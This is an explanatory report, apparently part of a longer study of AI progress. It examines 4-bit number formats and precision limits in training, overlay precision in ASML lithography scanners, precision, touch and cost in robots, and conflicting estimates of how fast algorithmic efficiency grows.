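Block scaling works around the narrow range by giving each small group of numbers, called a block, its own scale factor. The chip divides every number in the block by this factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 6, and then rounds the results. If the largest number in a block is 0.06, for example, the scale factor is 0.01, and four of the block's numbers might change as follows.

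| Original | Divided by 0.01 | Rounded to 4 bits | Multiplied by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6 | 6 | 0.060 |
| −0.021 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.020 |
| 0.013 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Without the scale factor, all four would have rounded to zero. But if the block also contained an outlier of 0.6, the scale factor would be 0.1. The first number would become 0.05 and the other three would round to zero.

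With smaller blocks, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32, which saves a quarter of a bit per number. But its scale factors can only be powers of two, which often leaves the top of the 4-bit range unused.

Rounding needs more care in training than in inference because training consists of very many small corrections, called gradients. If every 1.3 were rounded up to 1.5, the corrections would be consistently too large. Stochastic rounding removes this bias by rounding 1.3 up to 1.5 with a probability of 60 percent and down to 1 with a probability of 40 percent, which gives 1.3 on average. The random Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block before rounding so that an outlier spreads over all of them.

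### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA combined these techniques in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent, though NVIDIA suspects the gap was partly noise.

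In 4-bit training, only part of the computation uses 4 bits. Linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and NVIDIA kept 16 percent of them in BF16. It also kept the attention calculations at higher precision and stored the master copy of the weights in 32 bits. When every linear layer used 4 bits, the last few layers caused training to fail.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether better techniques would remove that restriction. They trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, which uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Their best recipe, with the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16, ended with a loss less than 1.2 percent above that of full BF16 training for the dense model and less than 0.81 percent above it for the mixture-of-experts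 model. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the gaps were larger by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points. These differences are several times the variation between repeated runs.

With every layer in 4 bits, even the best recipe failed on the dense model after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first, so short experiments are poor evidence about long runs. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut the gap from 0.94 to 0.59 percent on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but trained it on only 60 billion tokens. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and found gaps from 0.87 to 6.53 percent, depending on the recipe. The smallest gap again came from keeping the final layers in BF16.

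Even a 1 percent gap in loss takes a lot of extra training to close. In NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, MXFP4's loss was about 1 percentage point worse than NVFP4's, and MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match it. At the same rate, closing gaps of 0.8 to 1.2 percent would take 28 to 45 percent more training. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from one model.

Whether 4-bit training is worth the higher loss depends on how much faster it is. NVIDIA's recent chips multiply matrices four to six times as fast in 4 bits as in BF16. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports a speed-up of only about 20 percent for the whole training process. A fourfold speed-up produces that overall gain if it applies to just 22 percent of the running time. At the rate above, a 20 percent gain would not make up for even the smaller loss gap. Switching to BF16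 near the end, as Dory's developers did for the last quarter of training, can narrow the gap but gives up some of the speed. Larger models may gain more because they spend more of their time multiplying matrices.

Measuring training compute in FLOP counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If developers move to 4 bits, part of the growth in compute will come from operations that each contribute slightly less to the model.

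### How few bits are enough

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that this source of growth will continue. Dally was more optimistic in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk. He conceded that the next step after 4 bits would be harder, but saw "room for a bunch of doublings" and pointed out that coding methods can store numbers in less than one bit each on average. Such coding saves memory and data traffic, but it helps arithmetic less because the chip generally has to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

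Number formats can also improve without using fewer bits. In a logarithmic format, for example, multiplication becomes addition, and the largest rounding error at 4 bits is 9 percent, versus 13 percent in a comparable floating-point format.

The practical limit depends on when shorter numbers stop being worth their cost in accuracy. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits to find out. They concluded that low precision acts like a reduction in the size of the model. A model with *N* parameters whose weights have *P* bits performs like one with

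*N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Similar factors apply to the model's intermediate results. At 16 bits the exponential term is tiny, so the first halving costs almost nothing, but each further halving costs more.

If the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, halving the bits lets the same compute train a model twice as large. This is worthwhile only if the model keeps more than half of its effective parameters. The fraction it keeps depends on the number of bits, not on the total compute, so the best precision is the same for small and large training runs. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the best precision is 7 to 8 bits, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to compensate.

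Later work lowered the estimate of the best precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula fitted floating-point formats poorly and placed the optimum between 4 and 8 bits. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a better rounding method that kept training stable even at 1 bit. With the same resources, however, 4 bits worked best, slightly ahead of 3 and consistently ahead of higher precisions. Better rounding methods lowered the optimum from 8 bits to 4, so it is not a fixed physical limit, and the hardware gain depends partly on algorithms.

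Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to fewer bits after training did more damage when the model had been trained on more tokens per parameter. Past a certain point, additional training made the rounded model worse. They suggest that more training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Rounding does the most damage to small models trained on far more data than used to be standard, which developers now favour because they are cheap to run.

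It is less clear whether the penalty grows with scale. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of training and concludes that low precision need not limit how accurate a model can get, since a larger model and longer training can keep reducing the error. However, rounding can change the exponent that relates error to compute, depending on where in the calculation it happens. If low precision worsened the exponent, a large enough training run would lose more from rounding than it gained from faster operations.

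Halving the number of bits twice more would make chips about four times as fast, if each halving doubled their speed as earlier ones usually did. That equals two years of growth at the rate of Huang's law, and it can happen only once. Complex instructions can't add much more speed either, because their overhead is already down to about 11 percent. Without the gains from fewer bits and complex instructions, Dally's twelve-year gain falls from 4,800 times to 12 times, or from about 2 times a year to 1.23.

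Recent chips also suggest a slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, NVIDIA's B300 of 2025 is 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 of 2022, so speed grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But the B300 has two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so each piece is only about a quarter faster than the H100.

If chips could no longer gain speed by using fewer bits, growth in training compute would slow less than these figures imply. Chip speed in leading training runs has grown far more slowly than Huang's law, and developers were still training models such as Llama 3 in 16 bits in 2024, so the halvings below 16 bits have probably contributed little to that growth. Inference would be affected more, because 8-bit and 4-bit numbers have been easier to use there.

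## How mechanical precision has improved, in chip factories and in robots

Transistors can shrink only as fast as chipmakers learn to place them more precisely, so part of the growth in computing power depends on mechanical precision. Robots depend on precision more directly, because their joints and fingers have to reach the right place.

A machine's *accuracy* is how close it comes to its target. Its *repeatability* is how closely it returns to the same place each time. Its *resolution* is the smallest movement it can make or detect. Suppose a robot arm aims ten times for a point 500 mm away and always stops between 501.98 and 502.02 mm. Its accuracy is poor, with an error of about 2 mm, but its repeatability is ±0.02 mm. Software can correct the 2 mm error by aiming for 498 mm, but it can't remove the remaining variation because the direction of each miss is unpredictable.

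### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi charted how the best achievable machining accuracy had improved and projected the trend forward. Some engineers call the chart the Moore's law of machining. Production Machining's *Where Are You on Taniguchi’s Chart?* explains the chart's three classes of machining. Normal machining covers ordinary lathes, mills and grinders. Precision machining includes diamond lathes and jig grinders. Ultra-precision machining includes the finest polishing and processes that remove or deposit material with beams of atoms or ions.

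The table gives the magazine's figures for 2009, Taniguchi's forecasts for 2020, and the rate of improvement needed to get from one to the other. A micrometer (µm) is a thousandth of a millimeter, and a nanometer (nm) is a thousandth of a micrometer.

| Class of machining | Accuracy in 2009 | Forecast for 2020 | Improvement per year | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 µm | 0.1 µm | 23% | 3.3 years |
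| Precision | 10 nm | 1 nm | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Ultra-precision | 1 nm | 0.3 nm | 12% | 6.3 years |

These rates are rough because the chart covers more than five powers of ten on one axis, so readings differ. Another reading puts the 2020 forecasts at 0.2 µm for normal machining and 5 nm for precision machining, which lowers the rates to 16 and 6 percent. Ultra-precision machining also has little room to improve, since 0.3 nm is about the size of a silicon atom.

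Later figures are hard to compare with the chart because accuracy depends on the size of the part. *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016) describes machines that make mirror segments for giant telescopes. One machine took 20 hours to grind a segment to within 1 µm of its intended shape, averaged over its surface. Polishing brought another segment, 1.49 meters across, to within 17 nm. That error is much larger than the chart's 1 nm, but it is only one part in 90 million of the segment's width, so it hardly refutes Taniguchi.

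The forecast looks too optimistic for ordinary workshops. The instrument maker Mitutoyo advertises an accuracy of 0.23 µm for its best coordinate measuring machines, which check the shape of finished parts. A workshop could not use one to confirm that it was machining parts to within 0.1 µm.

Machining has also become faster, which Taniguchi's chart doesn't show. In the 1990s, the makers of the Keck telescopes' mirrors finished one segment a month. At that rate, the roughly 800 segments of the Extremely Large Telescope would have taken 66 years. Its builders wanted to finish one a day. Working faster takes more power, and Shore said this energy makes precision harder to achieve because it heats and bends both the machine and the part.

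### How a scanner places a wafer

The most demanding use of mechanical precision is in lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuits. A scanner shines light through or off a patterned plate, the reticle, to project its pattern onto a silicon disk, the wafer. A chip may need sixty layers printed this way. The wafer leaves the scanner between layers for other processing, and when it returns, the next pattern must land exactly on top of the last, as CERN's *Precision Motion Control and Metrology in Lithographic Scanners* (2016) explains. The distance by which it misses is the *overlay error*.

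Raaijmakers (2021) describes how the NXT:2050i, a scanner from the Dutch company ASML, keeps this error to about a nanometer. The scanner clamps the wafer to one of two movable tables. A sensor finds up to 55 marks on the wafer and compares their positions with two marks on a reference plate beside it, to measure the wafer's position and how earlier processing has warped it. Another sensor maps the wafer's height, which can vary by 1,000 nm. The table then moves under the lens, where sensors in the same reference plate locate the projected image of the reticle. These measurements give the positions of both wafer and reticle relative to the plate, and therefore relative to each other.

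During printing, the reticle and the wafer sweep in opposite directions past a narrow slit of light. The wafer sits on a table, called the stage, that floats on magnetic fields. Precision machines generally track position with an interferometer, which counts wavelengths of reflected laser light, or an encoder, which reads fine lines on a ruler or plate. The NXT:2050i uses encoders that read grid plates fixed to a very stable frame. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, the machine's sensors measure the wafer's position 20,000 times a second to about 0.06 nm, while the wafer accelerates at 5 g and the reticle at 15 g.

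A feedback controller compares each measurement with the planned position and adjusts the force on the stage to reduce the difference. At one meter per second, however, the stage travels 50 µm between measurements, 50,000 times the permitted error, so the controller can't wait for an error to appear before acting. It also uses feed-forward control, which calculates the necessary forces in advance from a model of the machine. In a review of these positioning systems, Munnig Schmidt notes that feed-forward control requires almost perfectly reproducible motion, which the software then makes accurate.

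ASML's software, for example, corrects an error caused by the pellicle, a foil about 280 nm thick that keeps dust off the reticle. When the reticle accelerates, air pressure bends the foil, which bends the light and shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. Because the foil bends the same way on every sweep, the software can predict the shift to within 0.1 to 0.2 nm and cancel it, according to Raaijmakers. Lenses can also correct errors. *Overachieving with overlay control* (Middleton, 2023) describes a test in which adjusting the lenses reduced a mismatch between two layers from about 0.65 nm to 0.3 nm.

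### How fast overlay has improved

Early lithography machines had overlay errors of more than 300 nm. For ASML's immersion scanners, which print through a film of water and still handle most layers of an advanced chip, the error fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in 2019 and 1 nm in 2021. Precision therefore improved by 10.5 percent a year, which halves the error about every seven years. Output rose over the same period from 175 to 295 wafers an hour. Precision and output conflict, because a scanner can process more wafers if it spends less time measuring each one.

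The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes scanners that use it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists the scanners' overlay error, the misalignment between two layers, when each layer is printed on a different machine. This is harder than printing both on one machine. The error was 1.1 nm for the model introduced around 2021 and 0.9 nm for its successor, and ASML's target for 2032–33 is 0.7 nm. Meeting that target would mean an average improvement of only about 4 percent a year since 2021.

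High-NA scanners, a newer type of EUV scanner, gather light over a wider angle and so print finer detail. Intel finished acceptance tests of one in December 2025, with an overlay error of 0.7 nm, according to *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). ASML's target for its 2032–33 High-NA machine is "sub-0.7", which could mean almost no further improvement. The price has risen much faster than the precision, from about $180 million for the current standard EUV model to about $380 million for the High-NA scanner.

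### What chips would be without it

When a layer of a chip is slightly misaligned, its features touch those below over a smaller area. This raises electrical resistance, so the chip runs more slowly and uses more energy. A large enough misalignment stops the chip from working.

A rough calculation shows how much chip density depends on overlay. When chipmakers began printing 38 nm lines in two separate exposures, they had to keep the overlay error to about 7 percent of the line width, or 2.7 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860M DUV lithography machine* gives an overlay error of up to 12 nm for a scanner used on less critical layers. By the same 7 percent rule, that scanner could support lines no finer than about 170 nm, which is 4.5 times as wide, so about one-twentieth as many features would fit in the same area. Chipmakers could design around some of the misalignment, which would make the real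 loss smaller.

Precise alignment can also partly substitute for better optics. Without EUV light, chipmakers can still make "7 nanometer" chips by building up each fine layer from several coarser exposures, but this takes up to 34 patterning steps instead of nine, and every exposure has to line up with the others. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* says that High-NA scanners print features 1.7 times smaller, which allows 2.9 times (1.7 squared) as many transistors in the same area. Chipmakers get little of that benefit unless they also align the layers more precisely.

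Better overlay lets chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip and discard fewer faulty chips, so these benefits are already part of the growth in training compute. They are also modest by Dally's account, since the manufacturing process supplied only a small part of the gain in chip speed.

Precision also affects how many chips the world can make. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that ASML's standard EUV machines, which are needed to make advanced AI chips, are almost sold out through 2027. The compute trend already includes this effect too.

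### Motors, gears and prices

Robots are far less precise than scanners, partly because an arm magnifies small errors in its joints. If the shoulder of a one-meter arm turns a sixtieth of a degree too far, the hand misses by 0.29 mm (1,000 mm × 0.00029 radians).

Gears are a common source of such errors. Electric motors spin fast but push weakly, so most robots put gears between the motor and the joint, and gear teeth usually need a little play to turn freely. Suppose an encoder on the motor distinguishes 4,096 positions per turn and the gears turn the joint once for every 100 turns of the motor. The resolution at the end of the one-meter arm is then 0.015 mm. But if the gears have a sixtieth of a degree of play, the hand can move up to 0.29 mm without the encoder detecting it. Tighter gears or a second encoder on the joint would help but cost more.

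Humanoid robots need more precision motors than industrial arms and tend to cost more. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts six or seven precision motors in an industrial arm and 20 to 30 or more in a humanoid. It puts the cost of an industrial robot at $20,000 to $150,000 and a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts average selling prices for humanoids at up to $200,000 in 2024, and lists short battery life and wasted energy among the other obstacles to using them at home.

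It is hard to measure how fast robots improve because each new model differs from the last in many ways. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues made what they believe was the first attempt in *Measuring robot quality* (2022), using Japanese data from 1990 to 2018. They compared two price indices. One tracks what buyers pay per robot, without adjusting for improvements. The other, from the Bank of Japan, tracks the price of a robot of constant quality. Dividing the first by the second gives quality per robot. For example, if buyers pay 10 percent more per robot while the constant-quality price falls 10 percent, quality has risen by a factor of 1.10 / 0.90 ≈ 1.22.

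Fujiwara and colleagues built the first index in three ways and got similar results. Quality improved about three percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. They suggest that new ideas in robotics may be getting harder to find.

This is useful evidence about industrial robots in general, but weak evidence about precision, which is only one of the things buyers pay for. The index also leaves out the new uses that better software gives the same machine, so robots and their software together could have kept improving as fast as before despite the slowdown. The data end before the recent wave of investment in humanoids.

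### How much more slowly hardware improves than software

VerWey states that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators (the parts that produce movement) "evolve far more slowly than algorithms and software", and attributes this mainly to economics. Robot makers all use different designs, so a supplier sells hundreds or thousands of each part instead of millions. Thin profit margins leave little money for research and discourage new companies from entering the market.

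That could change if robots sold in large numbers. VerWey describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI makes robots more useful, investors pay for larger-scale production, and better hardware collects data that improve the AI. Some parts, including cameras, depth sensors and motors, have already become cheaper and better. But worldwide installations of industrial robots fell between 2023 and 2024, so this loop was not yet visible in sales.

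Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, makes a broader version of the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. He argues that the success of microchips has given people false expectations about everything else. Corn yields in the United States have grown 2 percent a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbogenerators grew 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century. Travel between continents sped up by 5.6 percent a year from 1900 to 1958, when the Boeing 707 arrived, and has barely sped up since. Most of Smil's examples improved by 1.5 to 3 percent a year.

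None of Smil's examples is a robot part, and some face physical limits that precision does not. For instance, a turbine cannot turn more than 100 percent of its heat into electricity, while a positioning error can halve many times before it reaches the size of an atom. Precision has improved faster than most of Smil's examples, though still far more slowly than AI chips.

| What improved | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
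|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Accuracy of normal machining, Taniguchi's forecast | 2009–2020 | 16–23% | 3.3–4.7 years |
| Overlay of immersion scanners | 2010–2021 | 10.5% | 7 years |
| Energy per kilogram of lithium-ion battery | 1991–2011 | 5.6% | 12.6 years |
| Overlay of standard EUV scanners, partly planned | 2021–2033 | 4% | 18 years |
| Most of Smil's examples | various | 1.5–3% | 23–47 years |

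The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects a limit soon on how far robot prices can fall. A chip can do the same work with ever smaller parts, but a robot that lifts a heavy box has to be strong enough to lift it. Brooks guesses that today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The price-performance of AI chips improves by the same factor every three and a half years.

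If a robot's ability were the product of hardware that improved 5 percent a year and software that doubled every year, hardware would supply only 7 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so its slow progress would hardly matter. But it matters a great deal if robots lack a capability without which better software can't help at all, and Brooks thinks the sense of touch is such a capability.

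### Why hands need touch

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. He considers it "pure fantasy" to think they soon will (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*). People handle objects with hands full of nerve endings that sense pressure, vibration and slipping. Most robot hands have little of this sensing, and video of people at work does not record what their hands feel.

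The physics of holding a cup shows why this matters. Two fingers that each press with a force *N* can support a weight *W* only if

2*μN* ≥ *W*,

where *μ* is the friction between finger and cup. A cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) with *μ* = 0.5 needs a force of 3 newtons from each finger. If the cup is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, it needs 7.5. The two cups may look the same to a camera. A person feels the wet one begin to slip and tightens their grip. A robot without touch could always squeeze hard, but then it would crush a paper cup. It could also estimate the force from the current in its motors, but friction in the gears tends to hide small forces.

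Robots' current abilities fit this argument. According to VerWey, humanoids can run half marathons and dance, but cannot handle tasks that require dexterity. Industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with soft, stretchy cloth. This does not prove that touch is what they lack, because cloth is also hard to model and robots have had little data for learning to handle it. According to Robohub, robots have for decades relied on cameras and laser range-finders and avoided physical contact, so engineers have had little practice in using touch.

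Touch sensors are also hard to manufacture. VerWey cites financial analysts who found that only a few parts still hold back mass production of humanoid robots: tactile sensors, planetary roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push), and sensors that measure force and twist in every direction.

### Whether learning can make up for imprecise hardware

Precise parts may matter less if a robot can see or feel its errors and correct them. An article in The Robot Report argues that rich sensing lets designers use less precise motors and parts made to looser tolerances. Similarly, most people can button a shirt using sight and touch, even though nobody can place a hand to within a tenth of a millimeter with their eyes shut.

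Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with cheap arms in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. Their two-handed system, ALOHA, cost less than $20,000, and its arms were accurate only to several millimeters. For each task, a person steered the arms through about ten minutes of demonstrations, and a neural network learned to imitate the movements from camera images and joint positions. It then succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks such as slotting a battery into place and opening a small lidded cup.

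The cameras made this possible by showing the gripper and the battery in the same picture. The network could keep reducing the gap between them even if the arm's estimate of its own position was several millimeters off. A scanner's software cancels the bending of the pellicle by predicting an error that repeats, whereas ALOHA's network could also correct errors that did not repeat, provided they were visible in the camera images.

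ALOHA is good evidence against the view that robots must wait for better gears. A person had already done every task by steering the arms, so the hardware was good enough and only the control was missing. It is also some evidence against Brooks's view on touch, because the system had no touch sensors. But a failure rate of 10 to 20 percent would be too high for a factory, and cameras cannot measure how hard a closed hand is squeezing. Learned control also cannot make a motor stronger or a battery last longer.

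However, it may make robots cheaper than Brooks expects. He bases his fourfold limit on how far prices can fall on how much smaller a robot could be. If cameras and learning let manufacturers replace precise gears with loose ones, the price could fall further without the robot getting smaller.

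## How fast algorithms and data become more efficient

Researchers can't measure the quality of an algorithm directly, so they infer it by comparing how much training compute different models needed to perform equally well. Their estimates of the efficiency gain range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times. Some researchers prefer the term "software progress", which also covers better data.

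### Holding capability fixed

One way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that, in image recognition, the compute needed to match ResNet-50, an influential neural network, halved every 17 months, so efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 a year. In translation, a transformer surpassed an older type of network three years later with 1/61 of the training compute, an efficiency gain of 3.9 times a year.

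Suppose four invented models all score at least 50 on some test.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 20 | 50 |
| B | January 2024 | 5 | 51 |
| C | July 2024 | 8 | 58 |
| D | January 2025 | 1 | 50 |

Model C does not count, despite its higher score, because B had already reached 50 with less compute. The least compute needed to reach 50 fell 20-fold in two years, so the gain is √20 ≈ 4.5 times a year. If A's developer had used three times as much compute for the same score, the estimate would be √60 ≈ 7.7 times a year, even though the later models would be the same.

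Real data can give much stranger results. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates of algorithmic progress can also differ tenfold depending on whether the chosen performance level is easy or hard to reach. Early models could reach an easy level just by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little. Older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, so the saving looks enormous.

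### Fitting a curve to many models

The other method fits a statistical model that relates capability to both training compute and release date. Any improvement that compute does not explain counts as algorithmic progress, so the estimate also includes any errors in the rest of the calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after accounting for labor and capital.

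Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by loss on two standard collections of text. In their equation, each parameter and each token of training data becomes more productive at a constant exponential rate. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8 months, so efficiency multiplied by about 2.8 each year. The 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a yearly gain of 1.5 to 64 times. Epoch AI's summary of an earlier version, also titled *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, close to the earlier version.

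*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simpler equation,

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is capability on a scale that combines 38 benchmarks, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much *C* rises for each unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The paper's comparisons of different-sized models that a developer trained with the same recipe give an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach the same *C* therefore falls about sixfold a year, because ln *F* can fall by 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 and e^1.77 ≈ 5.9.

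On the same scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year. Better algorithms and data therefore account for a little over half of the improvement, and more compute for the rest.

The weak point is *k*, because only three families of models had enough data to estimate it separately. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family 20 times. Estimating *k* from all the models together gives only 2.7 times a year. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this fit attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to compute.

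### Whitfill's criticism

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation Ho and colleagues used wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory can use small experiments to find out how good its algorithms are before it decides how much data and compute to use.

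This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes all of their advantage to the data, so it overstates the value of data and understates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with better algorithms might use only a modest amount of data because its models are already ahead, while its rivals use huge datasets to keep up. Extra data would then seem to help little, and the fit would attribute too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms.

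Whitfill found some evidence for the second case. Loss falls with the amount of data *D* roughly as *D*^−β. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated logarithmic rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.8 times a year would become 2.8^(1/9) ≈ 1.12 times a year.

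Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low β to the scale of the models in their data. A simulation suggests smaller but still serious errors. When the true rate was 45 percent a year, the method estimated 16.5 percent if better algorithms tended to coincide with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 percent if they tended to coincide with less.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models within the same family, which removes differences between laboratories from the estimate of *k* but leaves only 12 models to estimate it from. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers choose the compute and algorithms themselves.

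### The estimates side by side

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median efficiency gain of 16 times a year across capability levels and a subjectively weighted average of about 60 times a year.

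In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running trained models to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of competition between sellers, they looked only at models whose weights are public. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about a factor of 3 each year.

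In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter. Ho's best guess was that algorithms and data become 10 times more efficient each year, including gains from post-training.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical | 2.8× | 1.5×–64× (90% interval) |
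| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, since 2023 | Statistical | 6× | 1×–50× across model families |
| Same | Same | Fixed capability | 10× | 2×–400× across capability levels |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | Fixed capability | 16× or 60× | 2×–200× (80% interval for the next year, around 20×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running finished models | Adjusted prices | 3× | not given |
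| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | Judgment | 10× | 2×–50× (80% interval) |

Two of these estimates, one for training and one for the cost of use, are close to 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats them as agreeing and pools both with other estimates, including one that the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the similarity is a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that the cost of use has fallen mainly because developers can make small models imitate ever better large ones, and that training became more efficient before 2023 for other reasons.

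Newer evidence has not narrowed the range much. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work, had no overall estimate later than Ho's. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a newer Epoch AI price study that used GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The cost of answering a question at a fixed score on the test fell by a factor of 13 a year. Dividing by the growth in price-performance of 1.49 times a year leaves a factor of 8.7, but some of that may reflect lower profit margins rather than better algorithms.

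### Why the estimates disagree

The simplest reason is a shortage of data. Each model in these studies needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of its training compute, but companies often keep the compute secret, so a fixed-capability trend may rest on only a few models. At one of Scher's capability levels, the estimated gain was 30,000 times a year. Results are less extreme where the compute is better known. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. Epoch AI converts this into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

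The highest estimates also measure something different, namely how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. A developer that is catching up has advantages the leader lacked, because it knows the level is reachable, can copy published methods, and can use the leader's model.

Distillation, the usual way of doing this, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives an efficiency gain of about 33 times. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and the two together took 103 percent of BERT's compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but does not by itself produce a model more capable than the teacher.

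It may also explain why followers stay close to the leaders. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, models with public weights lag the best closed ones by only about four months, because competitors can query a closed model to extract useful data, though not its developer's training tricks.

It is less clear how much distillation distorts the estimates. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowered the estimated gain slightly, from 6 times a year to 5, although one would expect them to raise it. This is only weak evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because developers rarely disclose it and some models in the main analysis may also have been distilled.

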